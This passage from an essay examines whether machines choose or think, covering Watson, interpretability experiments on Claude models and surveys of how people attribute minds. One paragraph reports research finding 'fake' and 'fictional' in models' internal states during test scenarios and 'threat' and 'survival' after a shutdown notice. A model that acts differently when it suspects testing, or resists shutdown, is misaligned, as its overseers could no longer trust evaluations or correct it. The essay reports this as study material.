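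A tossed coin can also land either way if we leave out the details of the toss, even though it doesn't choose how to land. List can exclude the coin because it has no beliefs or goals. But an incompatibilist will object that leaving details out of a description doesn't give anyone the power to act differently. List would answer that explanations in terms of agency are often the best we have and can describe something real. That is plausible, but it doesn't yet show that an action the description leaves open is up to the agent.

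List doesn't want to say that chess computers have free will. He says we could describe one without mentioning choices, by a rule that gives the next position for every position on the board. He says something similar about thermostats. A thermostat's rule fits into a sentence, but nobody could write out such a rule for Deep Blue, because chess has too many positions. The only practical way to state the rule is to describe how the machine searches through the alternatives and compares them. List admits in a footnote that a rule which still relies on the machine's scoring formula may not have got rid of choice. He also says that a system so complex that other explanations become infeasible deserves the same treatment as people. By that standard, Deep Blue has a better claim to free will than he allows.

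Frank Martela applied List's approach to software agents in a 2025 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. His main real-world example was Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager proposes tasks for itself, writes code to carry them out, revises the code when it fails, and saves what works. Martela also considered an imaginary assassin drone. He argued that we can't understand either agent's behavior unless we suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He called this functional free will, and said that it doesn't imply consciousness or a power to alter the physical chain of causes.

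One objection is that Voyager's designers gave it the overall goal of exploring and making new discoveries. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can be agents in a limited sense but argues that any goals they set for themselves serve goals that people have set. Popa gives the example of a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed, but its designers decided that it should encourage people to seek help.

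A goal can belong to someone even if it came from someone else, as when a teacher gets a pupil to want to solve a problem. But the pupil can later decide that the problem isn't worth solving. If Voyager can revise its plans but not its goal of exploring, it has reasons for each step but can't consider whether exploring is worthwhile.

List's requirement that beliefs and goals make the difference also applies to the experiments with tools. He notes that when we ask why an agent did something, we usually mean why it did that rather than something else. An agent calls a weather service rather than a translator because the user asked for a forecast, and a request for a translation would have led to a different call. But it may call one weather service rather than another only because that service was listed first. In that case, by List's standard, the agent controls which kind of service it uses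 but not which of the two weather services it calls.

### Three programs compared

The table shows how the requirements for choosing apply to the program that selects a sorting routine, a chess program such as Deep Blue, and a software agent that selects tools. It lists the two senses of "could have done otherwise" separately.

| Requirement | Sorting program | Chess program | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
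| Alternatives | Two routines | All legal moves in the position | The listed tools, or using none |
| Comparison | Two estimates | Likely consequences of the moves | Fit between request and descriptions, but also position and wording |
| Reasons of its own | No | For moves, but not for winning | For steps, but perhaps not for the overall goal |
| Otherwise in similar circumstances | Only near 44 items | Often | Often |
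| Otherwise in exactly the same circumstances | No | No, if deterministic | No, if deterministic |

The sorting program barely qualifies, because only the programmer knows that its two numbers stand for amounts of work. With 1,000 items, no small change to the list would make it run insertion sort. If choosing only means using a comparison to select between alternatives, the program chooses, and so does a pair of scales that tips a parcel into one of two bins.

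The chess program has a much better claim to be choosing. It plays move A because B and C allow stronger replies, and a human player could give the same reason. If the best reply to A became stronger, the program would play something else. It can't question whether winning matters, but people rarely do that during a game. It seems fair to say that the program chooses its moves, as long as this doesn't imply that it wants anything or knows it is playing.

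The software agent can take account of reasons its designers never considered. If a user mentions that she doesn't trust a certain weather service, the agent may use another, even though nobody wrote a rule about that service. This makes its selections more like human choices than a chess program's are. But because the agent takes its reasons from text, whoever writes the text can influence it, whereas nobody could have made Deep Blue prefer a move by calling it the most effective one.

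## Whether answering from stored information is thinking: Watson to language models

A software agent can get a forecast by calling a weather service, but IBM's computer Watson had to find every answer in its own memory. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, by searching text its engineers had stored in advance. The search for Novak ends when two names match, but Watson's clues were in ordinary English, sometimes with puns, and the stored text rarely had a clue's exact words next to the answer.

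### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* contestants press a buzzer when they want to answer, and a wrong answer costs them money, so a good player has to know when to keep quiet. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, estimated that a machine would have to answer about 70% of the clues to compete with champions, get more than 80% of those right, and take no more than three seconds over each. Watson dealt with a clue roughly as follows:

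1. It looked for the word that shows what kind of answer the clue asks for. One clue describes a "maneuver" from the 1500s that involves two chess pieces of the same colour (the answer is castling).
2. It searched its stored text for passages similar to the clue, as the American Statistical Association explains, and took possible answers from them.
3. It ran more than 100 scoring programs, by the count of IBM Research (2010), which weighed the evidence for each candidate from different angles.
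4. It combined the scores into one confidence figure for each candidate, using a method that it had learned from earlier clues.
5. It pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the best candidate was above a threshold.

No single scoring program had to be reliable. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Communications of the ACM that the idea was to combine many imperfect ones.

Ferrucci and his colleagues illustrate the value of confidence scores with a system that would get 40 of 100 clues right if it answered them all. If the scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones and the system answered only the 50 clues with the highest confidence scores, those would include all 40 right answers, and it would be right 80% of the time. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, the system would be right 40% of the time however few clues it answered.

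Some clues contained a question within a question. One asked which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States lies farthest north. The designers wanted Watson to identify the four countries first (at the time, Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then pick the northernmost.

Watson's most famous mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, and Watson answered Toronto. Its confidence in Toronto was only 14%, against 11% for Chicago, and it would probably not have answered if it had had the choice, but every player must answer the final clue of a game. The New Atlantis (2011) commented that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports knows that Toronto isn't a U.S. city. Watson apparently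 treated the category as one more piece of evidence, which is sensible on average because *Jeopardy!* category names can mislead, but a person would have seen that this one ruled Toronto out.

### What Watson didn't know

Searle responded in *The Wall Street Journal* with an article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", which the blog post *Just FYI* quotes at length. He returned to his Chinese room argument, now calling the boxes of symbols "the database". He argued that Watson, like the man in the room, had no way to get from symbols to meanings.

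The headline is almost certainly true, but there are better reasons to believe it than the Chinese room argument. Watson had betting strategies, so some part of it must have kept track of the scores, but the scores affected only how it played. Someone who knows she has won can also tell a friend, stop worrying about the next clue or agree to a rematch. Watson could do none of this, and its stored text wouldn't have contained the answer to a clue about who won the match it had just played. Even a functionalist can therefore agree that Watson didn't know it had won. But these reasons depend on how IBM built Watson, whereas Searle meant his argument to apply to every possible program.

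Whether Watson thought about the clues is harder to say. During the broadcast, a display showed its three leading candidates and its confidence in each, and MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* praised the display for showing what the machine was considering. Like a contestant hesitating between two cities, Watson weighed conflicting evidence, which the binary search never has to do. But the contestant can draw on anything she knows about Toronto, while Watson could use only what its scoring programs measured.

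### A language model has no table of answers

Watson searched stored text, whereas a language model keeps only the weights produced by training on text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation to how likely each continuation of a text is, "not a table of canned completions". Lin distinguishes three places where a chatbot may have information: the weights, which stay fixed after training; the text currently in its input; and outside stores, such as a database. A chatbot that searches the web and answers from the results does something like Watson's second step. With search switched off, it can still answer "Paris" without a document to search.

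One could suspect that a language model's weights are a compressed version of Ned Block's imaginary table of conversations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, accept that models memorise some passages word for word and handle some tasks by shallow statistics. They argue that the same models handle other tasks in more sophisticated ways, so one has to ask how a model does a particular task.

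An experiment with a small network shows how researchers can tell whether a network has memorised its answers or calculates them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it to add on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got those right but failed on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After much more training, it began to get the rest right too. When the researchers examined the weights, they found that the network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by rotation.

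A table of the training sums would not contain the other sums, so the network must have calculated their answers. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a network usually becomes simpler inside when it changes from storing answers to calculating them, which is hard to explain if it is only storing more examples. The experiment shows that a trained network can do more than look things up. But a pocket calculator also gets sums right that it has never done before, and whether calculating is thinking remains as disputed for the network as it was for the calculator.

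### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

To find out how a large model recalls a fact, researchers need to know what its internal numbers stand for. They look for "features", patterns in these numbers that go with a particular topic. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature appeared when the input was a description of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, or a picture of it, and reached full strength only for that bridge.

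The researchers then held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answered that it had none, but now it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. They needed this step because a pattern can appear with a topic without affecting the model's answers.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used features to trace how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". Its training could have linked Dallas and capitals directly to Austin, or the model could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers built a substitute for the model out of features that are easier for people to label, and calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that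 favour naming a capital. Together these made "Austin" the likely next word.

They then checked this account in the original model. They gave it a similar sentence about Oakland, which is in California, and recorded the California features. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". The word "Dallas" was in the input throughout, so a direct link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers.

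The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two steps. They reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, so we can't assume that models usually recall facts this way. Still, the model resembles Watson answering the question about diplomatic relations, except that IBM's engineers designed Watson to split such questions and nobody designed the model's step through Texas.

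One can also swap a middle step in the binary search. If someone overwrites *low* and *high* with 1 and 249 after the second comparison, the program checks position 125 next. So a middle step that affects the outcome isn't enough to count as thinking. The Texas features probably have a wider use, because a representation of Texas can combine with "capital" to give Austin and with other requests to give other facts about the state. This is closer to how a person uses knowledge, since someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can use that fact when she wonders about the city's taxes or weather.

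Beckmann and Queloz count this kind of organisation as understanding because they take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected. On their account, a model can connect different descriptions of one thing, as with the bridge, or connect one thing to another through a fact, as with Dallas and Texas. It can also find a principle behind many facts, as the small network did with its clock. Someone who believes that grasping a connection requires awareness will reply that the experimenters have found connections in the model but haven't shown that it grasps them.

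### States that researchers can put into words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published research on a part of Claude models that they call J-space. The philosopher Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes it as an internal workspace. The model uses this workspace for problems that take several steps, but not for routine work such as keeping track of grammar.

The researchers read its contents with a "Jacobian lens". A Jacobian is a table of how much each result of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. It can show which words an internal state makes a model more likely to produce, even before the model writes anything. According to Sekatskaya, the lens picked out "fake" and "fictional" while models were processing certain test scenarios, and "threat" and "survival" after a notice that the model was about to be shut down. The researchers took these words from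 the models' internal states, so they didn't have to trust what the models wrote about themselves.

Sekatskaya compares J-space with the global neuronal workspace theory of the human brain. On this theory, specialised areas do routine work, and information becomes available for reasoning and speech when the brain broadcasts it widely. She leaves open whether J-space involves consciousness but thinks the research "decisively" establishes that something analogous to human deliberation determines what the models write.

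If the states in the workspace affect the model's later steps, as she reports, that is good evidence that it does more than match surface patterns, but weaker evidence about what the states are. Someone reading a spy novel may have the word "threat" in mind on every page without feeling threatened. A model that receives a shutdown notice would need some representation of threats just to continue the text sensibly. To show that the state works like a wish to survive, experimenters would have to add or remove it and see whether the model's efforts to stay running changed.

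### Must a thinker be rational?

All these experiments look for thinking inside the model. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that it can't be there, because a thinker must respond correctly to its evidence:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

The argument is valid, because if ChatGPT did think, it would have to be both rational and not rational. According to Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), Stoljar and Zhang call something rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from confirm or entail the belief it ends with.

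People often reason badly, so Stoljar and Zhang claim only that the first premise is generally true. In its defence, they argue that if something never responded correctly to its evidence, we should conclude that it isn't a thinker at all, rather than that it is a hopelessly irrational one. This defence is narrower than the premise, since a creature that got a third of its inferences right would also fail their definition of rationality, though it would be far less irrational.

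Stoljar and Zhang hold the second premise because they think any beliefs ChatGPT starts from would be about words, such as that "Austin" often follows "the capital of Texas is". If it concluded from these that Austin is the capital of Texas, it would be confusing facts about words with facts about the world. The models of 2026 make fewer mistakes, but that alone doesn't refute the premise, because a newer model could answer more questions correctly and still be confusing the two.

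But facts about words can be evidence about the world. People who write about the capital of Texas mostly know what it is, so their repeated naming of Austin confirms that Austin is the capital. Most people who have never been to Texas believe it on similar grounds. The premise also fits current systems less well than it fits a chatbot that only continues text. A software agent can run code and read the error message, and many models accept photographs. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that a model receives these as more numbers to continue from. But the brain, too, receives only signals from the senses, and we don't conclude that people's beliefs are all about signals.

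Stoljar and Zhang allow that the model's conclusions might also be about words. Its inferences would then be correct, but it would learn nothing about the world, which Stoljar and Zhang see as little comfort for believers in thinking machines. However, something that reasoned correctly about words would still be thinking, even if it had a strange kind of mind, so this possibility counts against their conclusion.

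Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, that these are still inferences, and that making an inference is thinking. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong doesn't deny that the pupil made one. They add that the main theories of inference also count incorrect inferences as inferences. Cameron Buckner's theory, for example, covers lions that have learned to hunt giraffes stuck in sand. A lioness who attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow, and gets kicked, has still judged the situation, though badly.

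This is right about single mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang were writing about something that gets every inference wrong. A chess player who makes an illegal move is still playing chess, though badly, but not if every move is illegal. If anything irrational must think, and anything that thinks must be rational, it follows only that nothing is thoroughly irrational. To refute the first premise, Gottlieb and colleagues need to show that a thoroughly irrational thinker is possible, which the examples of the pupil and the lioness don't do.

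### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that language models have mental states that represent the world. If so, they propose, models probably think only by association. When the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, one idea has set off another without her drawing a conclusion. We call this thinking when a person does it, so they see no reason not to call it thinking when a model does.

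They distinguish association from inference by what it takes to change each one. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel ill at the smell after learning that the real cause was poison. An association weakens if one half of it keeps occurring without the other (extinction), or if a reward or punishment gives it a new value (counterconditioning). An inference should stop when the person learns that one of her reasons was false.

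Gottlieb and colleagues then consider how people change language models. If engineers train a model on the single sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". If they continue training it on Wikipedia, where the two words seldom occur together, the habit fades, which looks like extinction. If human raters give a model low scores whenever it writes "that's a stupid question", it stops writing it, which looks like counterconditioning. Engineers can also make a model's choice of words more random. Like putting electrodes in someone's brain, this would disturb any kind of thinking, so it doesn't show which kind there was.

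Conversation is the hard case, because a model told that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7 can answer that 4 gives 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association. But they hold that any beliefs a model has are in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. Since someone can act for a reason only if she believes it, they conclude that nothing a user types can be the model's reason for changing its answer.

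The claim that a model's beliefs must be in its weights is doubtful. Some people with brain damage can't form lasting memories but can still follow a conversation. If a man with this condition says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas and is told that Baltimore isn't in Texas, he may take back what he said. If he does, he has responded to a reason, even if he forgets it within minutes. The text in a model's input could serve as the same kind of short-term memory.

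Their comparison with lutefisk supports the same conclusion. Information about the poison doesn't relieve the woman's nausea, but a model that reads a correction will often change its answer at once. This doesn't prove that the model infers anything, since the new words might only trigger different associations. Anthropic's tracing experiment is also inconclusive. "Texas" and "capital" could together trigger "Austin" by association, or the model could be applying something more like a rule.

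If association is enough for thinking, much of what people do when they recall a fact counts as thinking, even when a name just comes to mind. A language model that answers from its weights could then be thinking in roughly Rapaport's minimal sense, but only if it has mental states. Without them, one pattern causing another is not thought.

### From answering to knowing

In 2025 the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a much bolder view, that models such as ChatGPT have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that saying a model is "just" predicting words no more rules these out than saying people are just firing nerve cells rules them out in people. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then argue that answering a question normally involves knowing the answer, that knowing something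 involves believing it, and that acting involves intending.

Critics usually argue that models lack some feature that thinking requires, such as a body or contact with the things their words refer to. Cappelen and Dever reply either that models have the feature or that thinking doesn't require it, often because some people lack it too. They add that if it is clearer that ChatGPT thinks than that it lacks the feature, anyone who insists that thinking requires the feature should conclude that ChatGPT has it. They answer the complaint that models invent facts and reason badly by saying that people do too.

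Much depends on what "answer" means in the first observation. Watson answered clues, and a talking clock answers when someone presses a button to ask the time. If the clock really does answer, then answering doesn't imply knowing. But if "answer" applies only to those who know what they are talking about, people who doubt that ChatGPT knows anything will also doubt that it answers. Cappelen and Dever can make a stronger case for a language model than for a clock, because the model can explain an answer, correct it and use it in another task. But then the evidence is the whole range of connected abilities. Functionalists would look for the same evidence, although Cappelen and Dever say their approach isn't functionalist.

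Lin is more cautious and counts both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs have no understanding at all" as misconceptions. He recommends describing which tasks a system can reliably do and not treating fluent writing as evidence of beliefs or desires. This is good advice for testing software, but it doesn't address Cappelen and Dever's argument, which relies on what the model does with its answers as well as how fluently it writes them.

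### Computation and living bodies

Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that computation probably isn't enough for consciousness, which may depend on being alive. One can copy a program from one computer to another because the program is separate from the machine. Seth sees no such clear separation in a brain, where the cells and their activity change each other. He cites research suggesting that nerve cells may fire partly to cope with harmful by-products of their own metabolism. If so, a chip that replaced a cell and fired exactly as it did would need something like a metabolism too, which makes Pylyshyn's story of gradually replacing a brain's cells with chips harder to imagine than it first seems.

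Seth also holds that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive. The brain predicts and regulates things like heartbeat and temperature, and he thinks emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation. A language model has no body to regulate.

This is more specific than Searle's claim that brains have certain causal powers, and biologists can investigate it. But even if metabolism shapes everything brains do, it might be only the way evolution happened to produce consciousness. Seth accepts that he hasn't proved his case. He also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so he can allow that a computer solves problems without experiencing anything. His view counts against thinking machines only if thinking has to be conscious. Sekatskaya agrees that human feelings probably depend on human biology, but she considers it "pure speciesism" to require them of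 anything that thinks.

### The Chinese room since language models

People who deny that language models understand anything have adapted Searle's story. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that it takes one person's place. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

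Searle's man follows rules that somebody wrote, whereas the octopus, like a language model, picks up patterns for itself, so the octopus story avoids the objection that nobody writes a model's rules. The story has done less well as a prediction, because present-day models can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that the models draw on the advice of people who knew what bears were.

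Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a conclusion like Searle's for different reasons. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions are behind them, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. One reply they consider is that a model can borrow the meanings of its words from other speakers, as people often do. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms when she says "elm", because she defers to those who can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that we can assume a model defers to anyone.

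On the other side, Cappelen and Dever advise their readers to ignore both the octopus and the room. This fits their method, which starts from what the model does, whereas both stories start from a description of the mechanism.

Defenders of the systems reply can make more use of the room now that researchers can read parts of the rule book. Anthropic's experiment would amount to finding the slip on which the man, following his rules, had written the symbol for Texas, and changing that symbol to the one for California. The answer would change from Austin to Sacramento, and the man wouldn't notice. Defenders can take this as a sign that any knowledge of Texas in the room is in the rules and the slips, where Searle didn't look for it. Searle's defenders can reply that the slip only holds another symbol the man doesn't understand, and that the researchers have only found out which symbol leads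 to which.

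## How people use "think" and "choose" of machines

Cappelen and Dever start from what anyone would say about ChatGPT, and Hauser starts from what his readers would say about a computer that recognises a command. None of them counted how many people talk this way or asked what they mean by it. Other researchers have since done some of this with surveys, experiments and counts of words in print.

### A robot among people, animals and God

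Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 surveys that 2,040 people completed online. The surveys covered 13 characters, including a five-year-old girl, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that reacts to people with facial expressions and babbling sounds. In most surveys, the respondent compared the characters on a single ability, such as feeling pain, remembering things or thinking. For each of the 78 possible pairs, the respondent said which character had more of that ability, or that the two were equal.

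The researchers then looked for abilities that put the characters in a similar order, and found two groups. They called one Experience, which includes hunger, pain, joy and consciousness, and the other Agency, which includes self-control, planning, memory and thought.

An ability's "loading" measures how closely it follows a group, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Gray and colleagues report that memory had a loading of 0.91 on Agency but only 0.33 on Experience. Thought had loadings of 0.73 and 0.68, and consciousness 0.69 and 0.71. So respondents ranked the characters in much the same way for thought and consciousness, but rather differently for memory. Someone who argues that a phone thinks because it searches its memory is moving from "memory", which people largely separate from feeling, to "thinking", which they don't.

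These comparisons can't show that anybody believed Kismet thinks, because a respondent could rank the robot above the dead woman while believing that neither thinks. Respondents were also told that Kismet "perceives" social signals, which is already mental language.

### Remembering, choosing and having thoughts

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) thought this method revealed how people compare characters, not how they think abilities fit together. If one group ranks characters for joy and another group produces the same ranking for pain, it doesn't follow that anyone connects joy with pain. So they asked each person about many abilities of one character. In their first study, 405 American adults each saw a photograph of a beetle or a robot and rated it from 0 to 6 on 40 abilities. They repeated the study with 406 more people, and later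 had 431 people each rate one of 21 things, from a stapler to an adult human.

Every time, the abilities fell into three groups, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. Participants readily credited the robot with seeing things and sensing temperatures, but not with free will or telling right from wrong. The table gives the first study's loadings for the most relevant abilities.

| Ability | Body | Heart | Mind |
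|---|---|---|---|
| Doing computations | −0.73 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Remembering things | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Making choices | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning about things | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Having thoughts | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Being conscious | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Having free will | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The statistical method keeps the three groups uncorrelated, so one can estimate the correlation between two abilities by multiplying their loadings in each column and adding the products. For having thoughts and being conscious, this gives (0.51 × 0.71) + (0.55 × 0.36) + (0.21 × 0.12), or about 0.59. People who gave a high score for one therefore tended to give a high score for the other. The same calculation gives only 0.15 for having thoughts and remembering, and −0.17 for having thoughts and doing computations.

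This casts some doubt on Hauser's premise that calculating is thinking, which he expected people to find obvious. If the participants had believed that computing is enough for having thoughts, they should have given high scores for thoughts to whatever they scored high for computing. The negative figure partly reflects the difference between robots, which compute, and beetles, which get hungry, so it doesn't mean that participants took computing to rule out thought. Hauser could also say that "having thoughts" suggests more than "thinking" does, but Gray and colleagues asked about "thinking" and found a similar link with consciousness.

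"Making choices" has an estimated correlation of 0.41 with remembering and 0.29 with free will. People seem able to say that a machine, such as a chess program, makes choices without implying that it has free will.

"Holding beliefs" fell into the heart group, along with guilt and pride. Weisman and colleagues suspect that most people take "beliefs" to mean personal or moral convictions, whereas philosophers mean anything that someone takes to be true. McCarthy used the word in the philosophers' sense when he said that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. A public survey about his claim might show only whether people think thermostats have convictions.

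These participants were all American. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a study of how American adults think about the minds of infants and children, found a similar division between bodily sensation and cognition, and cites evidence that people in diverse cultures make it. But culture has some influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which East Asian participants' belief that objects have a life or spirit went with crediting robots with thought but not with emotion, while Western participants showed the opposite pattern. An argument based on what "we" say may therefore depend on which people are included.

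### Robots that behave exactly like babies

McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, tested whether people think behaviour is all that matters. Their participants read about a company that makes robots out of silicon and steel. Nobody can tell its robot baby from a real one, even after watching it for a whole day. Its robot koala, robot praying mantis and robot Venus flytrap are equally convincing. Participants then considered events such as a bee stinging both the robot baby and a real baby, and rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that each would feel pain. Other questions were about itches, warmth and pressure.

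The researchers recruited 100 people and kept the 81 who answered all the comprehension questions correctly. These participants were much less willing to attribute sensations to the robots than to their living counterparts. They were more willing to attribute sensations even to a real Venus flytrap than to the robot baby. In a second study, with 170 people, those who did well on a test of careful reasoning were generally even less willing to say that the robots felt anything.

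This is evidence against the idea, which Turing's game might suggest, that ordinary people judge minds by behaviour alone. It is weaker evidence against functionalism, because the robot's internal structure in the story was very different from a baby's. Participants also read at length about silicon and steel, then rated each robot immediately before the living thing it copied, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast.

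The results concern sensations, so we can't simply extend them to thinking. In an earlier experiment by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, most people said that a robot called Jimmy could see red but tended to deny that it felt pain. McLaughlin and Rose explain this by distinguishing two senses of "see". Someone who says that Jimmy sees red may mean only that it can pick out red things, as a butterfly can pick out yellow ones, and not that it experiences red. "Remember" is similarly ambiguous, so if people are asked only whether a robot remembers, we can't tell which sense they have in mind.

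### Chatbots, cars and blame

In research that Sentience Institute summarises, 975 people rated 26 entities, including some AI systems. On average, they rated the AI systems' agency, which covers abilities such as planning and acting, between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They considered ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock.

The comparison with ants is surprising because ChatGPT, unlike an ant, can plan a week's meals. The participants may have thought that a chatbot's plans aren't really its own, or that writing out a plan isn't planning. Either way, they weren't judging by the quality of the answers. In 2007, as Weisman and colleagues read the results, Kismet came out about the middle for Agency, but it was ranked against a different set of characters, some of which could do very little. The two results therefore don't show that people think less of machines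 now than they did then.

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found in 2024 that many people were willing to attribute some degree of consciousness to language models, and that more frequent users attributed more. This need not conflict with the comparison between ChatGPT and a rock, because pleasure and pain are only part of consciousness, and someone who thinks a chatbot might be slightly conscious can still give it a very low score. Experts are more doubtful. Freire and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey, about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82% rejected or leaned against it.

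In another study, Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more emotion were, if anything, slightly less likely to. So people judge a chatbot's intelligence and feelings separately, and the two judgments relate differently to what they do. The researchers didn't manipulate these beliefs, however, so people may have credited ChatGPT with knowledge because they already trusted its advice.

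People blame machines more than their ratings of the machines' agency would suggest. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. One explanation is that "responsible" can mean only that something caused the harm, as when we say that a storm was responsible for a flood. The question was about moral responsibility, but people may not distinguish the two meanings.

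Someone who says that a machine only did what somebody programmed it to do is presenting it as an instrument and directing attention to its makers. Work by Petersen and Almor, cited by Freire and colleagues, provides some evidence that describing AI systems as agents or as instruments affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. But this effect doesn't show which division is right. A lawyer can also make a defendant seem more or less guilty by describing the same act differently.

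### Mental verbs in print

Studies that count mental words in writing about AI seem to conflict. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied news writing and were surprised to find that journalists didn't typically describe AI in human terms. According to News From The States, they concluded that even a verb such as "learns" doesn't always treat the technology like a person in context. By contrast, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, found some humanlike description of AI in 88% of news articles and 74% of abstracts from a leading conference on language technology.

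Both results could be true, because most articles can contain a humanlike description of AI even if few sentences do. Suppose an article has 20 sentences about AI, and each independently has a 10% chance of describing it in human terms. The chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so about 88% of such articles would contain at least one humanlike description.

Counting verbs also doesn't show whether writers mean them literally. Thellman (2026) gives the example of a historian writing that the Roman Empire feared retaliation from the Germanic tribes. Few readers would conclude that an empire has feelings. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, raises the same problem for psychologists. People will describe geometrical shapes moving on a screen as having beliefs and desires, but they don't believe the shapes have minds. Researchers who want to know what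 people believe about robots therefore have to ask whether people think robots really have mental states, as well as which words fit.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then supposing that it understands. More recently, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have objected to calling the text that a language model writes before its answer "reasoning", and prefer "intermediate computations". Freire and colleagues similarly suggest saying that a system's output contains an answer, not that the system knows it. Such cautious wording is sensible for anyone who wants to avoid suggesting more than the evidence supports, but using it doesn't show that the system knows nothing.

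### Turing's prediction

Turing expected that by the year 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In 2003 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s online article on robots that computer-controlled machines of the late twentieth century "could also think and remember". McLaughlin and Rose contradicted him, insisting that there were no thinking machines. They added that they were pleased that a later version of the article omitted the remark.

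Newspapers and research papers now commonly describe machines in mental terms, as Turing predicted, but he was wrong that people would stop objecting. In 2026 researchers still advise one another not to say that a model reasons, so educated opinion has not settled in his favour. Everyday speech may be closer to what he expected, since hardly anyone would correct a friend who says that her phone remembers the number. But the surveys suggest that people separate remembering from consciousness more easily than they separate thinking from it.

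### What usage can settle

In 1457 a court tried a sow and her piglets for killing a child. It convicted the sow but acquitted the piglets because it judged them too young to make informed choices. The court seems to have assumed that an adult pig can make them. It was wrong about pigs, and it would still have been wrong if everyone in the country had talked the same way. Likewise, even if every English speaker said that phones think, that would not show that they do.

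McLaughlin and Rose, who tell the story of the sow, accept that popular opinion can be mistaken. They see no reason to believe that a Venus flytrap feels anything, whatever their participants said. Yet they cite the same participants against the view that only behaviour matters, and argue that its defenders have to show that people are wrong. That would be reasonable if people could tell which things have feelings, but participants who misjudge a plant may be no better at judging a silicon baby.

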